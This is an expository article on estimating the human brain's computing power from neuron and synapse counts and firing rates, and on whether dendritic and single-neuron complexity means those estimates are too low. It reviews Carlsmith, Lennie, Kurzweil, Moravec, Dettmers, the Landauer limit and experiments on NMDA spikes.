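# Single-neuron and synaptic complexity as an objection to neuron-count estimates of the brain's computing power

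## How the brain's computing power is estimated from neuron and synapse counts

An estimate of the human brain's computing power is an estimate of how fast a computer would have to run to do what a brain does. Such estimates matter mostly to people who forecast artificial intelligence. Since the 1970s, some of them have estimated the brain's computing power, plotted the price of computing over time, and looked for the year in which an affordable machine would match the brain. The most common method is to multiply the number of connections between brain cells by the number of signals each connection carries per second. Many neuroscientists reply that this method misses most of what a brain cell does. If each cell is itself a small computer, an estimate that treats it as a simple switch will be too low, perhaps by a factor of thousands or millions.

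### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It receives most signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own along a single long fibre, the axon, which splits at the far end into many terminals. A synapse is the place where a terminal meets another neuron, usually at a dendrite. In a typical synapse, a very thin gap separates the two cells.

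Pumps in the neuron's outer membrane keep different concentrations of ions (charged atoms) inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane called the membrane potential. When this voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow through them, and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon to its terminals, where it can trigger the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the gap between the two neurons. The neurotransmitter opens channels in the receiving neuron, which moves that neuron's voltage a little closer to its threshold or, at an inhibitory synapse, a little further away. Neuroscientists often describe the size of this effect with one number per synapse, the synaptic weight.

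The simplest model, the point neuron, ignores the cell's shape and treats the dendrites and cell body as a single point that keeps a running total. Each arriving spike adds its synapse's weight to the total, and the neuron fires when the total passes a threshold. An input's effect doesn't depend on where it arrives on the dendrites or on what neighbouring inputs are doing. Neuroscientists don't think real cells are this simple, but the model is convenient for estimating computing power because each spike arriving at a synapse counts as one addition.

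The usual unit for such estimates is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making foundation then named Open Philanthropy, is the fullest treatment of the brain in these terms. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, given the right software, and does not claim that neurons perform FLOPs. He sets aside memory and the speed of moving data, either of which can limit a real computer's performance.

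### The counts

The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from the isotropic fractionator, a technique in which researchers break brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and count samples of it. This estimate replaced a traditional round number of 100 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the available studies and argued that the data support nothing tighter than a range of 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the 86 billion figure against complaints about sample size and method. The disagreement hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because Goriely's range spans a factor of 1.6, while the other quantities in the calculation are each uncertain by a factor of ten.

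Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, can be seen only with an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. Researchers therefore tend to multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, which is somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. This gives about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) to 10^15 synapses for the whole brain. Because each synapse joins two neurons, *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) halves the product to avoid counting synapses twice, a small correction compared with the tenfold range of the estimate.

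The remaining quantity is how often spikes arrive at a synapse. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but in living animals they usually fire far less, between once every hundred seconds and ten times a second. Recordings probably overstate the average, because electrodes detect active cells more easily than quiet ones. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be close to silent.

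The best argument for a low average firing rate is based on energy. After each spike, a neuron uses ATP, its chemical fuel, to pump ions back across its membrane. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how much energy a spike uses in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and how much energy the cortex has available. From these he calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if he chose every parameter to make the estimated energy per spike low. He also estimated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that 13 per second would use more than the whole body does.

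How far to trust this estimate depends on how much energy a spike uses. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* reports Lennie's figure as about 2.4 billion ATP molecules. For rodents, *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives about 120 million, a twentieth as much, along with average firing rates of 1.5 to 4 per second. Part of the gap arises because the rodent figure covers only the pulse and leaves out its effects on the receiving neurons. Adding those, in the proportions of the same rodent budget, brings the figure to roughly 400 million, still a sixth of Lennie's. A recalculation in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (2010) uses the finding that mammalian spikes waste less energy than the squid spikes on which earlier budgets relied. It raises the firing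 rate that a rat's grey matter can sustain from 4 per second to 6.8.

Human neurons probably fire less often than rat neurons, which would support Lennie's low estimate. According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), energy use per neuron stays roughly constant across species, including those with larger neurons. A larger neuron with the same energy supply can presumably sustain fewer spikes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Several of the experts he spoke to used 1 to 10, and he grants that 10 is possible, though Lennie's estimate would then be too low by a factor of ten to a hundred. Lennie's figure should also be used with caution because it covers only the cortex, which holds about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and because the calculation needs an average over synapses, in which each neuron's firing rate is weighted by its number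 of outgoing connections.

### The sum

The formula is then

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

Assuming one operation per spike at each synapse, the low estimate is 10^13 FLOP/s, from 10^14 synapses each receiving 0.1 spikes per second. The high estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, from 10^15 synapses each receiving 1 spike per second. If the average rate were 10 spikes per second, the high estimate would rise to 10^16 FLOP/s.

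The estimate uses one operation for each spike through a synapse because a spike either arrives or does not, so the computer only has to look up the synapse's weight and add it to the receiving neuron's total, without multiplying. Artificial neural networks also need a multiplication, because their units pass on graded numbers, which researchers often compare to firing rates. That makes two FLOPs per connection, but it takes several spikes to convey a rate, so the number of FLOPs per spike may be no higher. The arithmetic also does not have to be as precise as a standard FLOP, which uses 32 bits. One study of synapses that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of each, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

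The formula leaves out two kinds of computation. The first is updating synapses that have not received a spike. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time-step, which at a thousand steps a second comes to between 10^17 and 10^18 updates per second. Carlsmith treats this as an inefficiency for engineers to remove, which seems fair, since a silent synapse in a point-neuron model changes nothing. The second is working out whether each neuron fires. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), allows at least 100 FLOP/s per neuron for this. Over 10^11 neurons that makes 10^13 FLOP/s, as much as the low end of the formula's estimate.

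Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, ran a version of this sum in a 2005 book and got a larger answer. He took 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections. He then gave each connection a reset time of five milliseconds, the interval before it can act again. Five milliseconds fits into a second 200 times, and 200 × 10^14 is 2 × 10^16, which he stated as about 10^16 synaptic transactions per second. The unrounded number is the "20 million billion calculations per second" that he quotes for the brain in Edge's *The Singularity*. (Allowing for complicated interactions inside dendrites took him to an upper figure of 10^19.)

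A reset time gives the maximum rate at which a synapse could work, but Kurzweil assumed that every synapse works at that rate. His 200 spikes per second is more than a hundred times the average rate at which, by Lennie's accounting, spikes would use more energy than the whole brain receives. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same 10^14 connections give a total of only 10^13 to 10^14 per second. His published figure looks less far off than this only because he assumed 1,000 connections per neuron, which is at the bottom of the usual range and offsets part of the high rate.

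Carlsmith collects about a dozen other estimates that multiply synapse counts by firing rates. Their results range from 10^12 to 10^17, in units that do not quite match, and he finds that most of the spread comes from the synapse counts and firing rates used. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, since a flaw in the method would affect them all. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, did estimate the number of spikes in a different way. He started with the energy a nerve impulse uses to travel one millimetre and calculated how many millimetres of travel the brain's energy supply can support each second. To convert distance into synapses, he reasoned in *Brain limits* that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, during which a signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres and crosses at most 100 synapses, or one per millimetre. This gave him about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per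 second. His simpler calculation, with 10^15 synapses each receiving ten impulses per second, had given 10^16.

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power without counting synapses. He estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the job of the retina, whose function he thought he understood, and scaled up to the whole brain. The retina is the thin sheet at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he describes it as making about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching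 the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

Both the retina estimate and the scaling factor are open to doubt. Carlsmith points out that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate motion, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adapt to changes in lighting. The scaling factor ranges from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's retina estimate implies between 10^12 and 10^15 for the brain. Moravec (2004) describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his own estimate rose. A rough count of switching operations gave 10^12 in the early 1970s. In the 1980s, he scaled up the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s, he scaled up the same retina estimate by volume, reasoning that brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14.

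Moravec offered one outside check on his estimate, the 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov by the computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so that the near-even match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate of the brain's computing power.

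Moravec's method has an advantage over the synapse sum because it does not depend on any theory of the single neuron. His estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to about 1,000 per second for each of 100 billion neurons, which he said is probably too little to simulate an actual neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Evidence that a single neuron is very complicated therefore does not show that the group's task is complicated too.

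### From a figure to a date

Forecasters turn such an estimate into a date by extending a curve of computer performance until it reaches the brain's estimated computing power. Moravec plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, for 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. He chose $1,000 because a human-like machine makes economic sense only when it costs less than a human, and he thought the supercomputers already close to his estimate for the brain were needed for more urgent work.

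Personal computers in 1997 ran at about 10^8 instructions per second. Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14, was a million times higher, or about twenty doublings. Performance was doubling every twelve months in the late 1990s, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every two years before that. Personal computers would therefore match the estimate in 2017, 2027 or 2037, depending on the pace. Moravec predicted "the 2020s", and in 2004 he said about 2030. By Carlsmith's figures, a graphics processor with about 10^14 FLOP/s cost around $10,000 in 2020, though a FLOP and one of Moravec's instructions are not quite the same unit.

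Kurzweil dated his predictions in the same way. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning, he estimated that all living humans together think at about 10^26 computations per second (10^16 for each of ten billion people) and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. He therefore placed the "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, around 2045. He gave 2029 as the date for a machine that passes for human in conversation. He thought this would take software as well as fast hardware, and expected the software to come from studying the brain.

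Because computing power grows exponentially, a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power causes a fairly small shift in the predicted date when computers match it. If the brain has ten times the estimated power, computers need a little over three more doublings, which take about three years at Moravec's fastest pace and under seven at his slowest.

### What the sum takes for granted

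One assumption behind the baseline of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, apart from the counts, is that one spike through one synapse takes about one operation to simulate. This holds if the receiving cell behaves like a point neuron, but not if the effect of a spike depends on where along a dendrite it lands and which other inputs arrive near it, since the computer would then have to calculate those interactions too. To allow for this, Carlsmith uses up to 100 FLOPs per spike, which raises his upper estimate to 10^17 FLOP/s.

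The second assumption is that only spikes through synapses need counting. Synapses also change as an animal learns, chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole groups of neurons respond, and the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as its neurons, exchange signals of their own. The formula includes none of these processes. Leaving one out would usually matter less than misjudging the computation per spike, which multiplies the entire sum. If neurons are a thousand times more complicated than point neurons, the estimate for the whole brain rises a thousandfold. A missing mechanism only adds its own term to the sum, and that term can be very small if the process is slow or rare, even if the process is vital to the brain.

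## The complexity objection and the figures put on it

Neuron-count estimates count one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse, and neuroscientists criticize this step more than any other. The best-known criticisms date from 2010 to 2015 and were directed at Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. These critics all thought Kurzweil underestimated the brain's complexity, but they drew different conclusions, and only one calculated how much computing power he thought Kurzweil had left out.

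### The critics and Kurzweil's replies

In August 2010 the technology press reported Kurzweil's prediction that researchers would reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade. He replied that he had said two decades and had meant only the basic principles. The reports included his calculation of how much software this would take. The human genome has three billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA, and each takes two bits to record. That makes six billion bits, which Kurzweil rounded to about 800 million bytes. Removing repetition would shrink this to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of those bytes to the brain and estimated that they were equivalent to a million lines of code.

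In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, rejected the premise that the genome contains a design for the brain. He argued that it contains recipes for proteins and rules for when to make them, and that the brain develops as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. A programmer who started from the genome would have to simulate all of that development to produce a brain. Myers gave the example of RHEB, a small protein that helps control cell growth. By Kurzweil's arithmetic, its 184 amino acids would come to about 12 bytes of code. But biologists learned what RHEB does only by experimenting on it and measuring what happened to other proteins, and Myers thought nobody could simulate a brain before knowing exactly how all its proteins work. He also objected that nobody could compute a protein's folded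 shape from its sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely removed that obstacle in 2020, at least for single proteins, but knowing a protein's shape still leaves much of what it does unknown.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from DNA. He had mentioned the genome to show that the brain's design is simpler than people suppose, and to counter the idea that copying it would take trillions of lines of code. He added that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, granted the repetition, but compared the cortex's pyramidal neurons to snowflakes, which are instantly recognisable as a type but each unique. He wrote that the differences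 between these neurons matter and that the genome does not specify them. His better argument was by analogy with an Intel processor, whose transistor count puts no limit on the complexity of the software that people later write for it.

Kurzweil seems right that the rules for growing a human brain are short, at least when written in a language that cells can read. Because a computer has no cells, a programmer would also have to write the cell's machinery into the program or find some other short description, and the genome argument doesn't show how hard either would be. Nor can we tell from a program's length how long it takes to run, since a few lines of code can take a supercomputer a year to execute. So even if Kurzweil was right about the million lines, that figure doesn't show how many FLOP/s the program would need.

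The next year Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. As AI Impacts summarises it in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, their argument is that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the necessary understanding would come too slowly for Kurzweil's date of 2045 because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that a computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and the environment have refined every neural circuit individually, and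 closer inspection keeps revealing more variation between neurons. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.

*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints Kurzweil's reply beside extracts from the essay. He argued that if every circuit were unique by design, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, more than the genome can hold. He conceded that experience adds a great deal of information, but said that AI systems can learn from experience too. His argument shows that evolution cannot have specified each circuit individually, but Allen and Greaves had also named the environment as a cause, and a circuit shaped by experience may be just as hard to understand. Kurzweil also said he wanted to learn how each type of neuron works, then how groups of neurons work together,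 and then use the same methods in AI, rather than simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it.

David Linden (2011), in *The Singularity is Far*, accepted more of Kurzweil's picture than the others did. Linden, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University, agreed that the mind resides in the nervous system and that the tools for studying it improve exponentially, but he denied that understanding does too. After the human genome was sequenced, the Allen Brain Atlas, a map of where the mouse brain expresses almost every gene, gave researchers a wonderful tool but few sudden insights. Linden thought the important discoveries in genetics had mostly come slowly, from small experiments. He specifically objected to "uploading", or scanning one person's brain in molecular detail and running it on a computer, which Kurzweil expected by the late 2030s, partly with the help of tiny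 robots in the brain. Linden replied that brain cells sit so close together that a robot seven microns across would wreck the tissue it was measuring. He gave no figure for the brain's computing power, and he expected science to solve the brain's mysteries eventually.

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil had relied on neuroscience that was ten years out of date. Newer experiments had shown that the electrical spikes dendrites produce are important for processing information. Dettmers took this to mean that one neuron does the work of a small convolutional network, the type of artificial neural network then standard for recognising images. He added that neurons adjust their proteins and gene activity in response to signals, and concluded that a single neuron is probably more complex than an entire convolutional network. Counting only the electrical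 activity, he estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million times the high end of the basic sum, and called this a lower bound.

### Three claims in one objection

These writers could all agree that "neurons are more complicated than Kurzweil thinks", but that could mean three different things. The first is that scientists must understand more before they can copy what the brain does. The second is that a faithful simulation of the brain would need more computing power than the basic sum gives. The third is that any machine with human abilities would need more computing power. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

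Allen and Greaves made the claim about understanding, and so did Linden. Their arguments don't depend on how many operations a neuron performs, and would be just as strong if the brain ran on 10^13 FLOP/s and nobody knew the program. Myers mostly made the same claim, arguing that nobody can simulate a brain without knowing its proteins. That suggests a simulation would need a great deal of computation, though he never estimated how much. RHEB doesn't support that suggestion, because a protein that regulates growth may be essential for building a brain while adding very little to the computation needed to run one from second to second.

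Only Dettmers argued directly that human abilities require the larger amount of computing power. He reasoned that brains use so much energy that food supply limits how many neurons an animal can have, so natural selection must have made their use of energy nearly optimal. He thought it arrogant for engineers to expect to match brains with far less computation when they do not know how the brain learns. But if his premise is right, it shows only that brains are energy-efficient, given the parts that living cells can make. Selection had no reason to minimise the number of arithmetic steps a digital computer would need to produce the same behaviour. Dettmers himself noted the comparison with aircraft, which fly without copying the complicated movements of a bird's wing. He thought it partly true, and asked how to decide which details matter.

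Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that the connections between neurons are far more complicated than the units of artificial neural networks, an admission reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. He argued, however, that a brain region is often simpler to describe than the neurons in it. Engineers need difficult physics to describe one transistor, but a few formulas describe a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers.

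Kurzweil supported this with programs that did the work of particular brain regions. Besides Moravec's retina, he cited the engineer Lloyd Watts, whose group had written software that locates sounds by the difference in arrival time at two sensors. Watts estimated that matching human performance would take 10^11 calculations per second. The parts of the auditory cortex that locate sounds contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by a thousand and got 10^14 for the whole brain. He also cited a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum that took 10^8 calculations per second, which is 10,000 per neuron, or 10^15 for 10^11 neurons.

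Both examples share a weakness with Moravec's estimate, because the brain region may do more than the program does. Neurons that locate sounds presumably also help to identify them. Kurzweil's extension of the Texas figure to the whole brain has a further problem, since most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with about four dendrites each, far simpler than the pyramidal cells of the cortex. The transistor analogy is of limited help because engineers design digital circuits so that the details of each transistor do not affect the result. Brains did not evolve under that constraint, and the variation that Allen and Greaves emphasised could be part of how a neural circuit works. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) makes the same point about current systems, noting that artificial networks lose the brain's diversity of neurons. The complexity of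 neurons does not by itself show whether this loss limits what the networks can do, which has to be tested by experiment.

### How the larger figures arose

Kurzweil's higher figure, 10^19 calculations per second, allows a thousand calculations for each synaptic event to cover the complicated interactions in the dendrites. He took the thousand from computer models of single neurons and multiplied it by his estimate of 10^16 synaptic events per second. He meant the result for uploading a particular person, which might require simulating individual neurons, and he thought 10^14 to 10^16 would probably be enough to match human abilities. At the more realistic firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same calculation gives only 10^16 to 10^17, which reaches the top of Carlsmith's range.

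The philosopher Paul Thagard put the figure at about 10^21 calculations per second in 2002, by treating the protein molecules inside neurons as processors. Dettmers gives about 10 billion proteins for a human cell, so 86 billion neurons would contain nearly 10^21 proteins. If each did one calculation per second, the brain would perform nearly 10^21 per second. But most proteins hold the cell together, carry materials around it or keep it alive. Counting each one as a processor assumes the point in dispute, that its state affects what the neuron computes on the timescale of thought.

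Dettmers's 10^21 came from a different calculation, in which Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum's outer layer, account for most of the computation. The brain has only about 100 million of them, roughly one neuron in 860, but each has about 100,000 synapses. He modelled each cell as a convolution, an operation that slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across an input. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results. Computing a convolution directly takes roughly as many multiplications as the input size times the filter size.

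For a Purkinje cell, Dettmers used 100,000 synapses over five time-steps, or 500,000 input values, and a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000 weights. Multiplying the two gives 2.5 × 10^10 multiplications for one pass in one cell, and 2.5 × 10^18 for all 100 million cells. The 50 billion granule cells add only about 2 × 10^14, because each has 75 input values and a filter of 60 weights. To reach his total of 1.075 × 10^21, the Purkinje cells would have to repeat the pass about 430 times per second, which is within the 50 to 1,000 firings per second he gives for most neurons. He may have grouped the factors differently, but these inputs do give a total of that size.

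The filter is the weakest factor. Dettmers states that Purkinje cells add their inputs linearly, meaning that the effect of each input does not depend on the others. If so, a program needs only one weight for each input value, so 500,000 multiplications replace 2.5 × 10^10 and the total falls by a factor of 50,000, to about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. He also grants that simulators can model the spread of charge through a cell with much less computation, and accurately enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution, which accounts for much of his figure, because a computer can learn its weights from data.

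His firing rates are also doubtful, because an average of 50 to 1,000 spikes per second across most of the brain would use far more energy than the brain has. This objection is weaker for Purkinje cells, which fire faster than most neurons and lie outside the cortex, the only region Lennie's energy estimate covers. Dettmers took the five time-steps from the 80 to 200 milliseconds that a person needs to recognise an object, divided into video frames. That period measures the whole visual system, but he used it as the memory of a single cell. Because the time-steps lengthen both the input and the filter, they multiply his answer by 25. He also writes that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, while the cerebrum, the large upper part that includes the cortex, carries out almost all of the brain's important functions. If so, a total that comes mostly from the cerebellum is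 a poor guide to what human intelligence requires.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, did not commit themselves to one figure. Their report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) asks what it would cost to run a simulation of a human brain at successive levels of detail:

| What the simulation keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
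| Electrical activity within the parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| Also the amounts of proteins | 10^26 |
| Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Also where the complexes are | 10^30 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The top figure is 10^43, though some later writers mistakenly give the maximum as 10^30, which is the figure for the level below. The figure for spiking neurons includes updates to silent synapses, which a more efficient program could skip. Participants in the workshop behind the report mostly expected that an emulation would need a level of detail between spiking neurons and small molecules, and the figures for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million. All of these figures are for simulating the brain. Estimating what human abilities require means first deciding which level of detail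 those abilities depend on, and the table does not show this.

### The ceiling from physics

Physics limits how many bits the brain can erase per second, and this limit can be calculated without knowing which parts of a neuron compute. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Dividing this power by the minimum heat per erasure gives a limit of about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second, which writers often round to 10^22.

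Carlsmith uses this limit to set an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. He reasons that the brain computes in irreversible steps, which discard information (for example, when a neuron turns thousands of inputs into a single decision to fire). Each step erases at least one bit, so the brain can take at most 10^22 steps per second. If a computer can replace each step with about one FLOP, it needs at most 10^22 FLOP/s.

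The brain probably works far below this limit. Its usual unit of energy, one molecule of ATP, releases roughly 8 × 10^-20 joules, nearly thirty times Landauer's minimum. If every operation used one molecule, the brain could perform only about 2 × 10^20 per second, less than the totals of Thagard and Dettmers. This argument is rough, because an operation that needs only a few ions to cross a membrane might use a little less than one molecule. Still, if the brain itself performed 10^21 operations per second and put all its energy into them, each could use only 2 × 10^-20 joules, a quarter of what one molecule of ATP releases and about seven times Landauer's minimum. A spike uses about 400 million molecules of ATP, counting its effects on the receiving cells. That is enough energy to erase some ten billion bits, but the spike reaches perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 synapses.

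Most of the levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's table lie above the ceiling without contradicting it, because the ceiling applies Landauer's limit to the information that the brain erases with its own energy. A computer that simulates the brain has a separate power supply, and it erases information mainly because it has to calculate each intermediate state and then overwrite it. Molecules in a cell move without any such calculation. A glass of water on a table consumes no power, but it contains about 8 × 10^24 molecules, and simulations of molecular motion typically advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. Even at one operation per molecule per step, an ordinary computer would need nearly 10^40 FLOP/s to simulate the glass in real time.

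The same difference may also weaken the ceiling as a bound on the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities. A physical process can do arithmetic directly that a digital machine must do in many steps. Kurzweil's example is a single transistor, which can multiply two numbers represented as continuous electrical levels, while a digital circuit needs thousands of transistors. If the brain's abilities depend on many processes of this kind, and no digital program has a shortcut for them, then the FLOP/s needed to match the brain could exceed the number of bits it erases per second. Carlsmith grants that the method is not airtight, and only some of the experts he consulted were quite confident in arguments of this type. He thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the limit allows, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

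## How dendrites process their inputs

Whether one operation per arriving spike is enough depends largely on what a neuron's dendrites do with their inputs. The best-studied case is the pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. It has short basal dendrites around its cell body and one long apical dendrite that extends towards the brain's surface. Thin oblique dendrites branch off the apical dendrite, which divides at its upper end into fine branches called the tuft. Anatomists number the cortex's layers from the surface down, so a layer 5 cell lies deeper than a layer 2/3 cell.

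### How voltage fades along a branch

When a spike reaches an excitatory synapse on a distant branch, current enters through channels called receptors and spreads along the inside of the branch, but some of it leaks out through the membrane and some goes into charging the membrane. From the late 1950s Wilfrid Rall, a biophysicist at the US National Institutes of Health, described this spread with mathematics that physicists had first developed for undersea telegraph cables. For a uniform branch without channels that respond to voltage, his equation is

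λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

Here V is the change in voltage from its resting level, x is distance along the branch and t is time. The time constant τ measures how slowly the membrane charges and discharges. The length constant λ measures how far a voltage spreads, and is longer in thicker branches because current flows through them more easily. If the input is steady and the branch is long, the solution is V(x) = V₀e^(−x/λ), so the voltage falls to 37 per cent of its value over each length constant.

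Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, measured how voltage fades along dendrites in living slices of human cortex. With one electrode in the apical dendrite and another in the cell body, they found a length constant of 195 micrometres for steady voltages, which means 13 per cent of a voltage is left after 400 micrometres. The cell bodies lay about 850 micrometres below the surface on average, and over that distance the same formula would leave about 1 per cent. A brief synaptic pulse fades more than a steady voltage because charging the membrane uses up part of it, and it also spreads out in time on its way to the cell body.

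Fading alone requires little change to the point-neuron sum. Rall's equation is linear, so the voltage produced by two currents together is the sum of the voltages each produces alone. A modeller can therefore account for distance by giving a faraway synapse a smaller weight and a slower effect, and the computer still does about one addition per spike.

The current through an open synapse depends on the gap between the local voltage and the voltage at which current would stop flowing. If a neighbouring synapse has already raised the local voltage, the gap is smaller and less current flows, so two neighbouring inputs on a passive branch produce slightly less than the sum of their separate responses. Inputs on separate branches interfere with each other less. Even a passive tree therefore has somewhat independent parts, an idea that *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human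 cortical pyramidal neurons* traces to Rall. But this interference only weakens the response to neighbouring inputs. The review *Local processors* describes how researchers moved away from the view of dendrites as passive cables after finding that branches can also respond with more than the sum of their inputs.

Rall's equation has no simple solution for a branching cell full of channels that respond to voltage. Researchers instead use a compartmental model, which divides the neuron into small electrical compartments and solves equations for each at every time-step. Gidon and colleagues' model has 101 basal and 81 apical sections, with no compartment longer than 30 micrometres.

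### Why clustered inputs can exceed their sum

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release the neurotransmitter glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors also need glutamate, but a magnesium ion blocks their channel at the resting voltage and leaves only when the nearby membrane is already excited. NMDA receptors also stay open longer. Gidon and colleagues' model uses a decay time of 35 milliseconds for them and 1.8 milliseconds for AMPA receptors.

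When several neighbouring synapses receive spikes at about the same time, their AMPA receptors raise the local voltage. This removes the magnesium plug from some NMDA receptors, whose current raises the voltage further and unplugs more. With the constant that Gidon and colleagues used for the magnesium plug, the NMDA conductance roughly doubles for every 9 millivolt rise in voltage while most channels are still blocked. Past a threshold, this feedback runs away and the branch produces a large, lasting pulse called an NMDA spike. Receptors without glutamate don't open, so the NMDA spike stays close to the active synapses.

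In 2004 Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller tested how much this affects the way inputs add up. They took slices of cortex from rats 18 to 28 days old and filled layer 5 pyramidal neurons with a dye that lights up when calcium enters, to see which part of a dendrite each stimulus reached. They placed two fine electrodes next to thin branches and activated synapses at each site separately, then at both together. Using an electrode in the cell body, they compared the response to both stimuli together with the sum of the separate responses.

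When the sites were 20 to 40 micrometres apart on one branch, weak inputs added up. Once the response at the cell body passed about 3.3 millivolts, the combined response jumped to an average of around 2.6 times the sum of the separate responses across 20 recordings. Very strong inputs gave slightly less than the sum, apparently because the branch was already delivering nearly all the current it could. The relation between expected and actual response was therefore sigmoidal (S-shaped). In 14 experiments on 13 neurons, inputs to different branches added up almost exactly over a wide range of strengths.

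In the 2004 experiments, the boost was strong when the input sites were within 40 micrometres of each other, weak at 45 to 80, and absent beyond that. A single fork in the dendrite between the sites removed most of it. The boost still occurred when the inputs arrived up to 40 milliseconds apart, although it shrank markedly after 15 to 25. To check the mechanism, the researchers blocked NMDA receptors with drugs, which abolished the boost in seven of ten neurons and cut it by about 80 per cent in the other three.

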